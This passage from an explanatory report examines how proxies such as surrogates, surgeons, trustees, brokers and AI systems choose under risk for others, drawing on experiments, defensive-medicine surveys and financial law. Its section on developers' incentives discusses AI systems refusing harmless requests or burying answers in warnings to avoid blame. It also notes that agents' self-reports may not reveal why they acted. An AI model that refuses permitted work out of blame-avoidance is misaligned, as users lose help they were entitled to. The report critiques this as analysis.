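3. She does the same for a doubled gamble, which gives the stranger a 50% chance of $37.

She finds the sure $18 and the gamble equally good for herself, so if she would give up $6 for the stranger to get the sure $18 but only $5 for the stranger to get the gamble, she is more risk-averse for the stranger than for herself. The researchers repeated the procedure with an 80% chance of winning, and with payments delayed by 7 or 14 days to measure impatience.

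About 20% of participants preferred even the smallest possible payment to themselves over a payment to the stranger in at least two of six questions about risk, and the researchers classed them as selfish. The table shows the results for the other participants under the new method and the usual one, in which choices for the stranger cost participants nothing.

| Participant's risk attitude | 50% gamble, costly choices | 50% gamble, free choices | 80% gamble, costly choices | 80% gamble, free choices |
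|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious for the stranger | 45% | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Equally cautious | 31% | 12% | 33% | 8% |
| More cautious for herself | 24% | 63% | 28% | 56% |

Under the new method, the largest group of participants was more cautious for the stranger than for themselves, though this group was never a majority. Under the usual method, the same people mostly appeared more cautious for themselves. Removing the selfish participants barely changed the results of the usual method, so selfishness doesn't explain the reversal. Agranov and colleagues put more weight on the new method because its results were more consistent and better predicted answers to a question they had held back. But that question, like the new method, asked participants to weigh their own money against a stranger's gamble, which gave the new method an advantage.

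The claim that people are also more impatient for others has less support. When the researchers compared answers directly, the largest group was equally patient for themselves and the stranger. The rest leaned toward greater impatience for themselves with the 7-day delay and neither way with the 14-day delay. A statistical model gives the opposite result, estimating that participants discount the stranger's delayed payments more heavily. The model also estimates more caution for the stranger. A sum x has a utility of x^0.62 when the participant receives it and x^0.55 when the stranger does, and the lower exponent implies more caution. A 50% chance of $100 is therefore worth about $33 for oneself and $28 for the stranger.

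But the formula has no separate number for how much participants care about the stranger's money. Suppose someone is equally cautious for herself and the stranger, with an exponent of 0.62, but values $18 for the stranger only as much as $12 for herself. The model can fit this only by lowering the stranger's exponent to about 0.53, so it mistakes her lower concern for the stranger's money for greater caution. This may help explain why the model classifies 81% of individuals as more risk-averse for others, about twice the share in the direct comparison.

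The direct comparison avoids this problem, because generosity affects the value of the stranger's sure sum and gamble alike, but it has two others. First, it increases the stranger's payments by 50% or 100%, so it works only if people don't become more cautious as the stakes rise. Second, participants may use risk as an excuse to be selfish. Agranov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Exley in which people used this excuse and were less willing to give to a charity when its payment was riskier. A participant who did the same here would put a low value on the stranger's gamble and keep the money, and her answers would look like caution on the stranger's behalf.

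### How well do proxies know what the principal wants?

*I can take the risk, but you should be safe* had participants read about situations involving physical safety and either choose for a friend or predict what the friend would choose. They chose more cautiously for their friends than for themselves, but predicted that others would take at least as much risk as they would. This suggests that the extra caution didn't come from a mistaken belief that others are timid. Participants seem to have asked what would be best for the friend, or which choice they could defend, instead of what the friend would do.

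Doctors commonly ask the relatives of an unconscious patient what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates do this. Patients stated which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates, usually close relatives, tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them.

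An accuracy of 68% may reflect very little knowledge of the patient. Suppose 80% of people would accept a certain treatment. A surrogate who simply reported her own wishes would, on average, match a stranger's 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and one who always predicted "yes" would be right 80% of the time. The real figures vary by treatment.

Surrogates seem to rely on their own wishes. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) found that surrogates' predictions of what patients wanted were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'. More recent experiments by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023), also suggest that people's own preferences bias their judgments about others. Relying on one's own wishes can be reasonable, because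 a daughter who resembles her mother may have no better evidence than her own reaction. But that reaction will mislead her when the two differ, which is also when her mother most needs an accurate proxy.

These studies measure agreement about treatments, not about risk attitudes. A son who wrongly predicts that his father would refuse surgery may have misjudged his father's caution or his father's feelings about living with a disability, and learning his father's risk attitude would correct only the first mistake.

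### From how people choose to how they should

The experiments weaken Buchak's appeal to ordinary practice. Her Risk Principle requires caution when the chooser knows nothing about the recipient's risk attitude, as is often the case in these experiments. Participants are more cautious for others than for themselves about health and monetary losses, but not about money in general, and they take more risk for others about relationships. However, her claim is about which complaints are reasonable, and people can act in ways they would find hard to justify to the person affected. A more direct test would ask recipients whether they resent a stranger more for losing their money by taking a risk than for missing a gain by being cautious.

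The results don't favor a risk-neutral default either. Batteux and colleagues describe choices closer to the average value as arguably more rational, which assumes that risk neutrality is the right standard. The strangers in their 2017 experiment were other participants, most of whom were risk-averse for themselves. A choice closer to the average value was therefore usually riskier than the one the stranger would have made, which makes it worse on the deferential view.

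People who choose cautiously for others do not always do so out of care. In *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019) found that people were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the risky option had the higher average value, so their caution cost the recipient money on average. The researchers linked this extra caution to participants whose other choices had shown anti-social motives. Fear of blame can also make a proxy cautious, whether or not caution is good for the principal.

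The evidence on surrogates affects the philosophical rules more directly, because some of them depend on what a proxy knows. The deferential view requires only that a proxy take reasonable steps to find out the principal's attitude and then make a best guess, so frequent errors don't refute it. But the Risk Principle treats known and unknown attitudes very differently, and a proxy who feels sure of the principal's wishes may only be assuming they match her own. If the risk-neutral brother at the bedside feels confident that his sister would also take the gamble, he should look for something she said or did that supports this. Without such evidence, he should treat her attitude as unknown, and the Risk Principle would then require him to choose the certain loss of two years.

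## When is a proxy's caution only protection against blame?

A proxy who knows what the principal wants may still choose something else to protect herself. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, describe managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm so they can blame the consultants if the plan fails. In a defensive decision like this, the person choosing believes another option would be better for the client or organization but picks the one that protects her if things go wrong.

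A surgeon makes a defensive decision if she thinks an operation is best for her patient but refuses to perform it because his family might sue her. If she refuses because she thinks the operation is too dangerous for him, her decision isn't defensive, even if she has misjudged the odds. An observer would see the same refusal in both cases.

### How blame distorts a choice

Suppose a patient has a disease that gives him a 20% chance of dying within a year. An operation would cure him, but 8% of patients die during it. He cares only about surviving the year. If he dies in surgery, his family will complain and may sue. If he dies of the disease, they will probably blame the disease. The table gives invented figures for what the surgeon would lose in money, time and reputation after each kind of death.

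| Surgeon's choice | Patient's chance of dying | What others see if he dies | Cost of a death to the surgeon | Surgeon's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 8% | A death in surgery | 100 | 8 |
| Decline | 20% | A death from the disease | 5 | 1 |

A surgeon who thinks only of herself declines to perform a dangerous operation, even though declining makes the patient two and a half times as likely to die. The patient's own risk aversion couldn't justify this seemingly cautious choice, because both options end in survival or death, and even the most risk-averse patient wants the better chance of survival.

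In other cases a doctor avoids blame by doing more. Suppose doctors scan 10,000 patients who are very unlikely to be seriously ill. The scans catch a dangerous disease early in two patients. False alarms send another 500 for a biopsy, which seriously injures five. Without the scans, the two could have sued over a missed diagnosis, while the five had agreed to a known risk. The doctors seem thorough, but more patients come to harm than would have without the scans.

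Fund managers face a similar pressure when their careers depend on how they compare with their competitors. Suppose a manager thinks a popular stock has a 60% chance of falling by 30% and a 40% chance of rising by 20%, for an average loss of 10%. If she buys it and it falls, most of her competitors will lose money too, so she has only a 5% chance of losing her job. If she holds cash and the stock rises, she will trail everyone else and have a 50% chance of losing her job. Her overall chance of losing her job is therefore 3% if she buys and 20% if she holds cash, so she can protect herself by taking a gamble that is bad for her clients. Artinger and colleagues see this pattern in some of the investing before the 2008 financial crisis, although they didn't measure it. They conclude that defensiveness differs from risk aversion because it can also lead people to take excessive risks.

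Real defensive choices are often less clear-cut than these. *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, a report from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that most defensive medicine has some benefit. Fear of liability makes doctors so intolerant of uncertainty that they order tests with very small expected benefits and high costs. A very cautious patient might want such a test, especially if an insurer is paying. The doctor's choice could then be right for him even though she made it to protect herself.

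### How common are defensive decisions?

In the best-known survey, David Studdert and colleagues questioned Pennsylvania doctors in May 2003, during a turbulent period for malpractice insurance. According to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, 824 doctors in six high-risk specialties replied, 65% of those approached. Of these, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used unnecessary imaging. In the previous three years, 42% of all respondents had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complex problems.

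In later surveys, the share of doctors who practice defensive medicine varies widely. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians* reviewed 27 studies of 14,603 doctors, and the share ranged from 6.7% of neurosurgeons in a Dutch study to 99.8% of general practitioners in an Iranian one. Part of such a gap can come from how researchers count answers. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 9% of 211 doctors said they performed unnecessary invasive procedures at least sometimes, but the figure rises to 36% if those who answered "rarely" are included.

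Needless procedures matter most here because they put the patient at physical risk. *Defensive medicine practices as a result of malpractice claims*, a 2023 survey of 1,797 doctors in Egypt, found that 61.4% reported performing them. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, a smaller Egyptian survey, found that 51.8% of 340 physicians did. The larger survey also linked defensive medicine to physical violence at work about as strongly as to malpractice claims, so doctors are protecting themselves from more than lawsuits.

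All these figures come from doctors' own reports. A doctor may not know whether she ordered a scan out of fear or out of concern, and doctors who want changes in malpractice law have a reason to report a lot of defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (2019) avoids this problem by comparing patients in the US military's health system who can sue with those who can't. Active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care at military facilities, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When hospitals on military bases closed, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. The study found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

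A 5% saving is compatible with a survey figure of 93%, because a doctor who orders one needless scan a year counts toward that figure. It also fits the wider research, which Harvard health policy researcher Jena says generally finds that malpractice exposure has only a modest effect on doctors. But doctors may be right that defensive medicine protects them. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* reports that obstetricians who performed relatively more C-sections were less likely to face a malpractice claim. The operations may have deterred lawsuits or prevented some of the injuries that lead to them, but we can't tell which from the correlation.

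Outside medicine, Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive. These figures are also self-reported, but here the researchers expect managers to understate the problem.

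Few of these managers seem to have worried about lawsuits. Of the examples they gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% were about giving in to pressure from superiors. To avoid a confrontation, one manager kept a senior colleague whom he expected to harm the team, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Managers whose teams looked for lessons after a failure, instead of someone to blame, reported fewer defensive decisions (a correlation of −0.31). That correlation doesn't establish what causes what, but *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides some causal evidence from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when employees couldn't safely admit mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic.

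### Accountability can also help the principal

If fear of blame were always harmful, proxies would do best when nobody could hold them to account. Experiments don't support this. Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014), in *Risk taking by agents*, had participants divide 100 points between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset had a one-third chance of paying a 250% return and otherwise lost everything, for an average gain of 16.7%. Some participants invested their own points. Others invested for a principal who could do nothing in response, or who could pay them a reward of up to 100 points. The expected returns in the study imply these average investments in the first of five rounds:

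| Whose points, and how the principal could respond | Points in the risky asset |
|---|---|
| Participant's own | 54 |
| Principal's, with no reward | 70 |
| Principal's, with a reward based on the decision alone | 50 |
| Principal's, with a reward after the result was known | 57 |

Proxies who answered to nobody took more risk than people took for themselves, and both kinds of reward removed most or all of the difference. If people's choices with their own points are a fair guide to what principals wanted, accountability brought proxies' choices closer to what the deferential view recommends. By the last round, three of the groups had converged, but proxies rewarded for the decision alone still invested less than people did for themselves, which suggests that accountability had made them too cautious.

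Having to explain a choice can instead reduce loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In *Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012), participants made risky choices that affected themselves and a passive recipient. Those who had to justify their choices showed less loss aversion. Pollmann and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may be hard to defend in a conversation, whereas a proxy who hopes for a reward tries to work out what the principal would like.

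Accountability matters most when a proxy profits from gains but doesn't share in losses. Stock options reward executives this way and can lead them to take more risk than shareholders want. *Reining in excessive risk-taking by executives* (Lefebvre and Vieider, 2012) tested whether stronger shareholder control would restrain them. According to Pollmann and colleagues, accountability reduced this excessive risk-taking.

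Responsibility can also change choices when the proxy has no separate interest to protect. In *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2015), the decision maker and the other person always received the same payoff. Being responsible for someone else made people more risk-averse about gains, but a general shift toward caution didn't explain the result. Someone who takes extra care because another person will bear the outcome may simply be taking the role seriously.

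### How to tell concern from self-protection

One test is whether the proxy stays cautious when nobody will learn who decided. If she does, fear of blame probably doesn't explain her caution. A surgeon who declines to operate because she couldn't bear to kill a patient would be just as cautious if she were anonymous, and so would Bovens's planner, who doesn't want a bad outcome to happen on her watch. The result is harder to interpret if the caution disappears, because the proxy may have been protecting herself before, or anonymity may have made her careless, as it perhaps did with Pollmann's unaccountable investors.

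Changing which mistakes people notice is more informative. Suppose the hospital starts to review the deaths of patients its surgeons declined to operate on. A patient's odds stay the same, so a surgeon who was already choosing for his sake has no reason to change her mind unless the reviews teach her something about those odds. If she starts operating on such patients without learning anything new, blame was probably influencing her.

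Sometimes the odds alone rule out a risk attitude as the reason for a proxy's caution. No risk attitude could justify the refusal in the table, so that surgeon has either made a mistake or is pursuing some other aim. This check is useful only in extreme cases, because reasonable risk attitudes differ so much that a defensive proxy can usually find one that fits her choice.

### Developers' incentives

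A company that builds an AI system has incentives like the surgeon's. If the system gives harmful advice, users may sue and newspapers may report it. If it refuses a harmless request or buries a useful answer in warnings, the user may lose just as much, but the company will rarely hear about it.

Companies can also protect themselves without making anyone safer. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a bereavement refund its chatbot had wrongly promised. They think the airline could probably have escaped liability with a disclaimer that the chatbot might be inaccurate, though this would have reduced customers' trust somewhat. The disclaimer would not have made the chatbot's answers more accurate.

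A developer may be tempted to have the user approve an AI agent's plan at the last second, which shifts blame to the user without reducing the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that investigators said would probably have prevented the crash. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only the driver.

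Self-protection can also push developers away from caution. If courts come to treat AI agents as true stand-ins for their users, a developer could reduce its liability by copying each user's risk attitude, including a reckless one. Users can also abandon a product that refuses too much, which gives developers a commercial reason to be less cautious.

A high rate of needless refusals is weak evidence about the motive behind them. Suppose a system refuses 10% of harmless questions about medicines. Its developer may be avoiding lawsuits or trying to prevent overdoses, or the system may be bad at telling safe questions from dangerous ones. The same uncertainty applies when models refuse to answer in tests of their risk attitudes.

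Asking a model why it was cautious is unlikely to settle whether it was protecting itself from blame. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) paired 800 agents built on Llama 3.3 70B in a game where two players jointly decided how much danger to accept for a larger reward. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame. Among people who had played the same game, those who took more credit for successes than blame for failures also tended to give their partner's payoff less weight. This link was weaker among the agents and disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on agents' own reports for oversight. The game didn't involve refusals, and other models may differ, but the results give some reason to doubt that a model's statements about blame reveal what produced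 its choices.

The developer's records would be better evidence. If a company counts harmful answers but not needless refusals when it evaluates a system, it has little reason to reduce the refusals, whatever its staff intend.

### Remedies

Artinger and colleagues recommend that organizations reward a good decision process instead of a good result, because a manager can't control the result. The surgeon would then face no penalty for a death in surgery if operating had been the right choice. This is hard to do. In an experiment by Baron and Hershey that Pollmann and colleagues cite, people rated decision makers as more competent when a random draw went well. A proxy can also fake a good process, as managers do when they hire consultants to endorse a settled plan. In Pollmann and colleagues' own experiment, only the proxies whose principals judged the decision without its result became too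 cautious.

Another remedy is to record the benefits lost through cautious choices. If the surgeon's penalty for a death after declining to operate were more than 40, instead of 5, her expected penalty for declining would exceed 8 and she would operate. A hospital can do this because it can find out what happened to the patients. Elsewhere, someone has to estimate what would have happened. The 2025 study of managers gives what its researchers call a first estimate of the opportunities lost to defensive decisions, 10.8% of the organization's annual revenue. An AI developer could have independent reviewers read a sample of refusals and judge how many requests were harmless. That would show how often the system refuses needlessly, but not how much the user lost from each refusal.

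A safe harbor protects a proxy from liability if she follows an agreed standard. If the surgeon's penalty for a death in surgery fell from 100 to less than 12.5, she would operate even if nobody reviewed her refusals. Studdert and colleagues called for clinical guidelines on the situations that most often prompt defensive medicine. The military study suggests that even complete immunity from lawsuits need not harm patients, but military doctors still answered to their superiors and colleagues. A developer with blanket immunity might face much weaker restraints, so making protection conditional on thorough testing and published results would be safer.

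The standard can be too cautious. If surgeons followed a guideline against operations like the one in the table, they would be legally protected, but more patients would die. Legal protection also does little for a manager who wants to avoid an argument with a colleague.

Developers can instead accept liability that would otherwise fall on users. Clatterbuck and colleagues commend Google for promising to cover the legal risk if someone makes a copyright claim against a user of its Duet AI tool. Users then have less reason to be defensive. But the company could now lose more from a harmful output, and no more than before from a needless refusal, so it should count needless refusals as well as harmful outputs.

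## What does the law require of those who manage other people's money?

Until the 1990s, American trustees had incentives much like the surgeon's. A court could make a trustee repay the loss if a risky investment failed, but she was usually not liable if she kept the fund in government bonds while inflation reduced its value. Lawmakers have since changed this rule and written others for brokers, financial advisers and employers who run pension plans. To do so, they had to decide whose risk attitude a proxy should use, including when the principal has said nothing about risk.

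### From approved lists to the whole portfolio

In a trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) traces the investment rules for trustees back to the South Sea Bubble, a speculative boom in shares that collapsed in 1720. English courts then settled on a list of acceptable investments, and such lists later became law in England and across the United States. They favored government bonds and first mortgages and tended to leave out shares.

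The highest court in Massachusetts rejected this approach in 1830, in *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*. John McLean had left $50,000 in trust to support his wife, with the capital to go to the college and the hospital after her death. The trustees, who were also his executors, funded the trust with shares his estate already held, some of them in manufacturing companies. The fund later lost value, and the two institutions asked the surviving trustee to cover the loss. The court refused. Justice Putnam reasoned that no investment was truly safe, since governments lose their credit in wars, banks' customers go bankrupt and titles to land prove bad. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. A trustee only had to act faithfully and use sound discretion, as prudent people do with money they mean to keep.

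Putnam also considered whether the trustees could follow McLean's own approach to risk. McLean had been a careful and successful investor who had put nearly half his property into manufacturing shares within a few years. Putnam thought this counted strongly in favor of the trustees' choice. But if McLean had been fond of lotteries, even a lucky record wouldn't have justified the trustees in buying tickets. This is close to the deferential view, with an exception for unreasonable attitudes.

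Most states had adopted Putnam's "prudent man" standard by the middle of the twentieth century, but judges gradually turned it back into a list by generalizing from individual cases until whole classes of investment counted as speculative. They also judged with hindsight. In 1931, a New Jersey court criticized executors for holding shares through the crash of 1929, claiming it had been common knowledge that August that a crash was almost certain. Because courts looked at each investment separately, a trustee could be liable for one failed share even if it had made sense as part of the whole fund.

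The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law for the states, changed this. By 2006, every state had adopted it or something similar. The *Maine Uniform Prudent Investor Act*, for instance, allows a trustee to buy any type of investment and requires courts to assess each one as part of the whole portfolio. The overall strategy must have "risk and return objectives reasonably suited to the trust". The trustee must diversify unless, because of special circumstances, the trust's purposes are better served without diversifying. Courts must judge her decision by the facts at the time she made it.

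### Why a volatile share can make a fund safer

Suppose a trust has $900,000, and each year is equally likely to be dry or wet. Shares in a seaside hotel gain 20% in a dry year and lose 10% in a wet one. Shares in an umbrella maker lose 25% in a dry year and gain 35% in a wet one. Both gain 5% on average.

| Portfolio | Dry year | Wet year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 in the hotel | +$180,000 | −$90,000 | +$45,000 |
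| $900,000 in the umbrella maker | −$225,000 | +$315,000 | +$45,000 |
| $600,000 in the hotel, $300,000 in the umbrella maker | +$45,000 | +$45,000 | +$45,000 |

On its own, the umbrella maker looks like a reckless investment, because it has an even chance of losing a quarter of its value. But a trustee who has invested in the hotel can remove all uncertainty about the fund's return by moving a third of the money into the umbrella maker. Under the old approach, a court might have made her repay the $75,000 that the umbrella shares lost in a dry year, even though the fund as a whole had gained $45,000.

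Real losses rarely offset each other so neatly. The general formula for the standard deviation of a two-asset portfolio, which measures how far its return typically falls from the average, is:

σ = √(w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂)

Here w is the share of the money in the first asset, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two assets' standard deviations, which are 15% for the hotel and 30% for the umbrella maker. The correlation ρ measures how closely their returns move together. It is −1 in the table, which brings the portfolio's standard deviation down to zero. If the two returns were unrelated (ρ = 0), the same mixture would have a standard deviation of 14.1%, slightly less than the hotel's 15%. If they always rose and fell together (ρ = 1), it would be 20%, and buying umbrella shares would have made the fund riskier than holding the hotel alone. The trustee therefore can't judge whether a share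 is prudent from its volatility alone, because the answer also depends on what else the trust owns.

The official commentary on the 1994 Act, which Sarenski quotes in *Uncompensated risk*, separates risks investors get paid for from risks they don't. People who buy shares in a start-up expect a higher return than they would accept from a mature company, because they are more likely to be disappointed. But nobody pays an investor extra for keeping all her money in one company when she could easily spread it across several.

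The law can require trustees to diversify without first determining anyone's risk attitude. Spreading money among investments with the same average return makes a risk-averse person better off and a risk-neutral person no worse off, so only a risk-seeking person has a reason to object. A trustee does need a risk attitude to decide how much of the remaining risk to take, for example how to divide the money between shares and bonds.

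### How much risk suits a trust?

People often use "risk tolerance" for two different things, which can lead to different answers here. In this report, risk tolerance is how much risk someone is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much loss her circumstances let her bear. In Buchak's theory, capacity affects a person's utilities, since a loss is a worse outcome if it makes her lose her home, while tolerance depends on her risk function.

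Trust law relies mostly on capacity to bear risk. A trustee has to consider when the trust must pay out money, how regular the income needs to be and what other resources the beneficiaries have. The commentary on the Act treats a trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means as less able to tolerate risk than one that builds up money for a rich young heir, without reference to whether the widow likes taking risks. As Schanzenbach and Sitkoff explain, the settlor's purposes determine how much risk suits the trust, rather than the beneficiaries' later preferences. A nervous heir therefore can't insist on bonds if his grandmother set up the fund for long-term growth. This arguably defers to the grandmother, though if she said nothing about risk, the trustee has to infer a suitable level from the purpose of her gift.

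The law sets no single level of risk for all trusts, and trustees can now be liable for taking too little risk as well as too much. Liability for taking too little matters because professional trustees typically earn less than 1% of a trust's assets a year, so they may care more about avoiding a lawsuit than about growing the fund.

In an earlier study of 1986 to 1997, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that institutional trustees held about 2 to 4 percentage points more of their assets in shares after their state adopted the new rule, mostly in place of government bonds. Their 2017 study found no such increase at the quarter of banks with the smallest average trust accounts. We would expect this if trustees paid attention to capacity, because a small trust can lose less before it has to cut its payments. But the data gave only an average for each bank, so we can't tell whether any particular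 trust took a suitable amount of risk. After the 2008 crash, some critics argued that the rule had encouraged trustees to buy too many shares, and they wanted to bring back approved lists. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think their results cast doubt on this criticism, though they don't claim that the new level of shareholding was right.

### What must brokers and advisers find out?

A broker or adviser can usually talk to the client, so the rules start by having them ask the client questions. The older American rule for brokers is *2111. Suitability*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Under this rule, a broker may recommend an investment only with a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the particular customer.

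Since June 2020, recommendations to ordinary investors have instead come under a stricter federal rule, *Regulation best interest* (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations), which requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest. According to the text published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), this means weighing risks, rewards and costs against the customer's profile without putting the broker's own interests first. Investment advisers owe their clients a similar duty under a separate law. Under the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on both groups, brokers and advisers should also consider reasonable alternatives, so a fund that would suit the client may not be good enough if a cheaper one would do the same job.

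The main law in the European Union is MiFID II, a 2014 directive on investment services. Delegated Regulation 2017/565 sets out the detailed rules.

| | FINRA suitability rule | Regulation Best Interest | MiFID II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Brokers' recommendations to customers outside the newer rule, such as businesses | Brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors | Investment advice and portfolio management |
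| Tolerance | Risk tolerance | Risk tolerance | Risk tolerance |
| Capacity | Finances, cash needs and time horizon | Finances, debts, cash needs and time horizon | Finances, including ability to bear losses |
| Goals | Investment objectives | Investment objectives and financial goals | Investment objectives |
| If the client doesn't answer | The broker may not guess, but may still recommend if she knows enough | The broker may recommend only with sufficient information | The firm may not recommend if it lacks the necessary information |

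FINRA's FAQ on the suitability rule defines risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to risk losing money for a greater return, which combines capacity and tolerance in one term. The EU rules treat them as separate requirements. An investment must match the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance, and she must also be financially able to bear the losses.

The EU rules in effect defer to a client's own attitude to risk, up to the limit of her capacity for loss. Suppose a client of 63 calls herself an aggressive investor. She has $200,000 and must repay a $150,000 mortgage in two years. If she puts everything into shares and they fall by 30%, she will have $140,000 and won't be able to repay the mortgage. If she puts only half into shares, she can still repay it even if they lose half their value. Her adviser should therefore recommend much less risk than she says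 she is willing to take. If a client is rich but timid, the adviser should respect his timidity, although he could afford to lose more.

These rules are less paternalistic than they sound, because they restrict what the adviser may recommend, not what the client may buy. If she orders a complex product without asking for advice, a European firm only has to check that she has the knowledge and experience to understand it. If she won't answer questions about her knowledge and experience, the firm must warn her that it can't tell whether the product is appropriate, and may then carry out her order.

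None of the three rules requires a proxy to assume that a client who asks for advice but withholds information is extremely cautious. Article 54 of the EU regulation forbids a firm to recommend anything if it hasn't obtained the information it needs. FINRA is more flexible. A broker can't make assumptions about what a customer has declined to reveal, but she may go ahead if the missing facts don't matter much. For instance, she might not need to know how soon a customer will want his money back if she only recommends investments that he can sell at any time. The difference is smaller in practice, since the EU ban covers only necessary information and FINRA also forbids recommendations without a sufficient basis. Proskauer's *SEC Staff Issues Bulletin on the Care Obligations of Advisers and Broker-Dealers* likewise describes sufficient information as a condition for giving advice under Regulation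 Best Interest.

A customer's answer can also be wrong or out of date. FINRA lets a broker rely on what a customer says unless there are warning signs, such as confusing questions or a customer whose mental capacity seems to be failing. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Issues Staff Bulletin Clarifying Care Obligations of Broker-Dealers* (2023), SEC staff expect firms to have good reason to believe their customer information isn't materially inaccurate, incomplete or outdated.

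Brokers also have less freedom than trustees to judge an investment by its effect on the whole portfolio. A broker may recommend a volatile share because it balances the customer's other investments, but only if she knows what those are and the customer agrees to this approach. Some customers want every investment to match their stated risk tolerance. They would refuse the umbrella shares even though the shares made their savings safer, and under FINRA's guidance their brokers must accept that choice.

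### Pension savers who never choose

Many American employers enroll their workers in pension plans automatically, and the plan has to invest a worker's money even if the worker never says how. In the past, many employers put this money in low-risk funds with low returns. The US Department of Labor attributed this partly to a fear of liability if the market fell.

In 2006, Congress told the department to write rules for default investments and left room for funds that aim at capital preservation, at long-term growth or at both. The department's 2007 regulation protects employers from liability for investment losses if they use an approved type of default and meet certain conditions. Workers must get notice in advance, for example, and must be able to move their money at least once every three months. The employer still has to choose and monitor the fund prudently. There are three main types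 of long-term default:

- a target-date fund, which shifts from shares toward bonds as a worker gets older
- a balanced fund, with a level of risk that suits the plan's members as a whole
- an account that a professional manages according to the worker's age or expected retirement date

A capital-preservation fund, which aims to avoid losses and earn modest interest, qualifies for special protection as a default investment only for the first 120 days after a worker's first contribution. This lets workers who leave soon after automatic enrollment withdraw their money without market losses. The 120-day limit doesn't apply to money that was already in certain stable-value funds when the regulation took effect. Employers may still use a capital-preservation fund as a long-term default, but they lose the special protection and have to defend the choice under the ordinary duty of prudence.

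The department set the limit because such funds are unlikely to earn enough over a working life to pay for an adequate retirement. Suppose a worker saves $5,000 a year for 40 years. At 1% a year above inflation, she ends up with about $244,000 in today's money. Suppose a mixed fund would instead give her a 10% chance of $150,000, a 40% chance of $350,000 and a 50% chance of $600,000, for an average of $455,000. If she values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, she would find the mixed fund as good as a certain $348,000. Even a very cautious person would then choose the mixed fund for her whole career over the fund that looks safest from year to year. But if anything below $200,000 would leave her in poverty, the 10% chance of $150,000 is worse than these figures imply, and she might reasonably prefer the safe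 fund.

The regulation doesn't require target-date funds to take account of a worker's risk tolerance or her other investments, so two 60-year-olds can get the same fund even if one owns a house and has a second pension and the other has nothing else. It requires a risk attitude that varies with age, but lets workers leave the default. That right protects workers who read the notice, but many of those in the default are there because they haven't paid attention.

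### Language models as investment advisers

Software can ask every client about tolerance, capacity and goals at almost no cost, but it must also use the answers. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether language models do so. Ross and Lo created 1,000 artificial client profiles and asked four of OpenAI's GPT models to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. The clients' ages ranged from 25 to 75, their incomes from $15,000 to $920,000, and their debts from nothing to about $2 million. Each profile also included one of four levels of stated risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive, and an investment horizon, from 1–5 years to over 30.

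The clients' characteristics varied almost independently of each other, so an aggressive client was about as likely as a conservative one to have large debts. Ross and Lo could therefore separate the effects of each characteristic. For each type of investment, they trained a simple statistical model to predict the language model's allocation from the client's characteristics, then measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions. The table shows the contribution of stated risk tolerance as a percentage of the total.

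| Model | Shares | Shares, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

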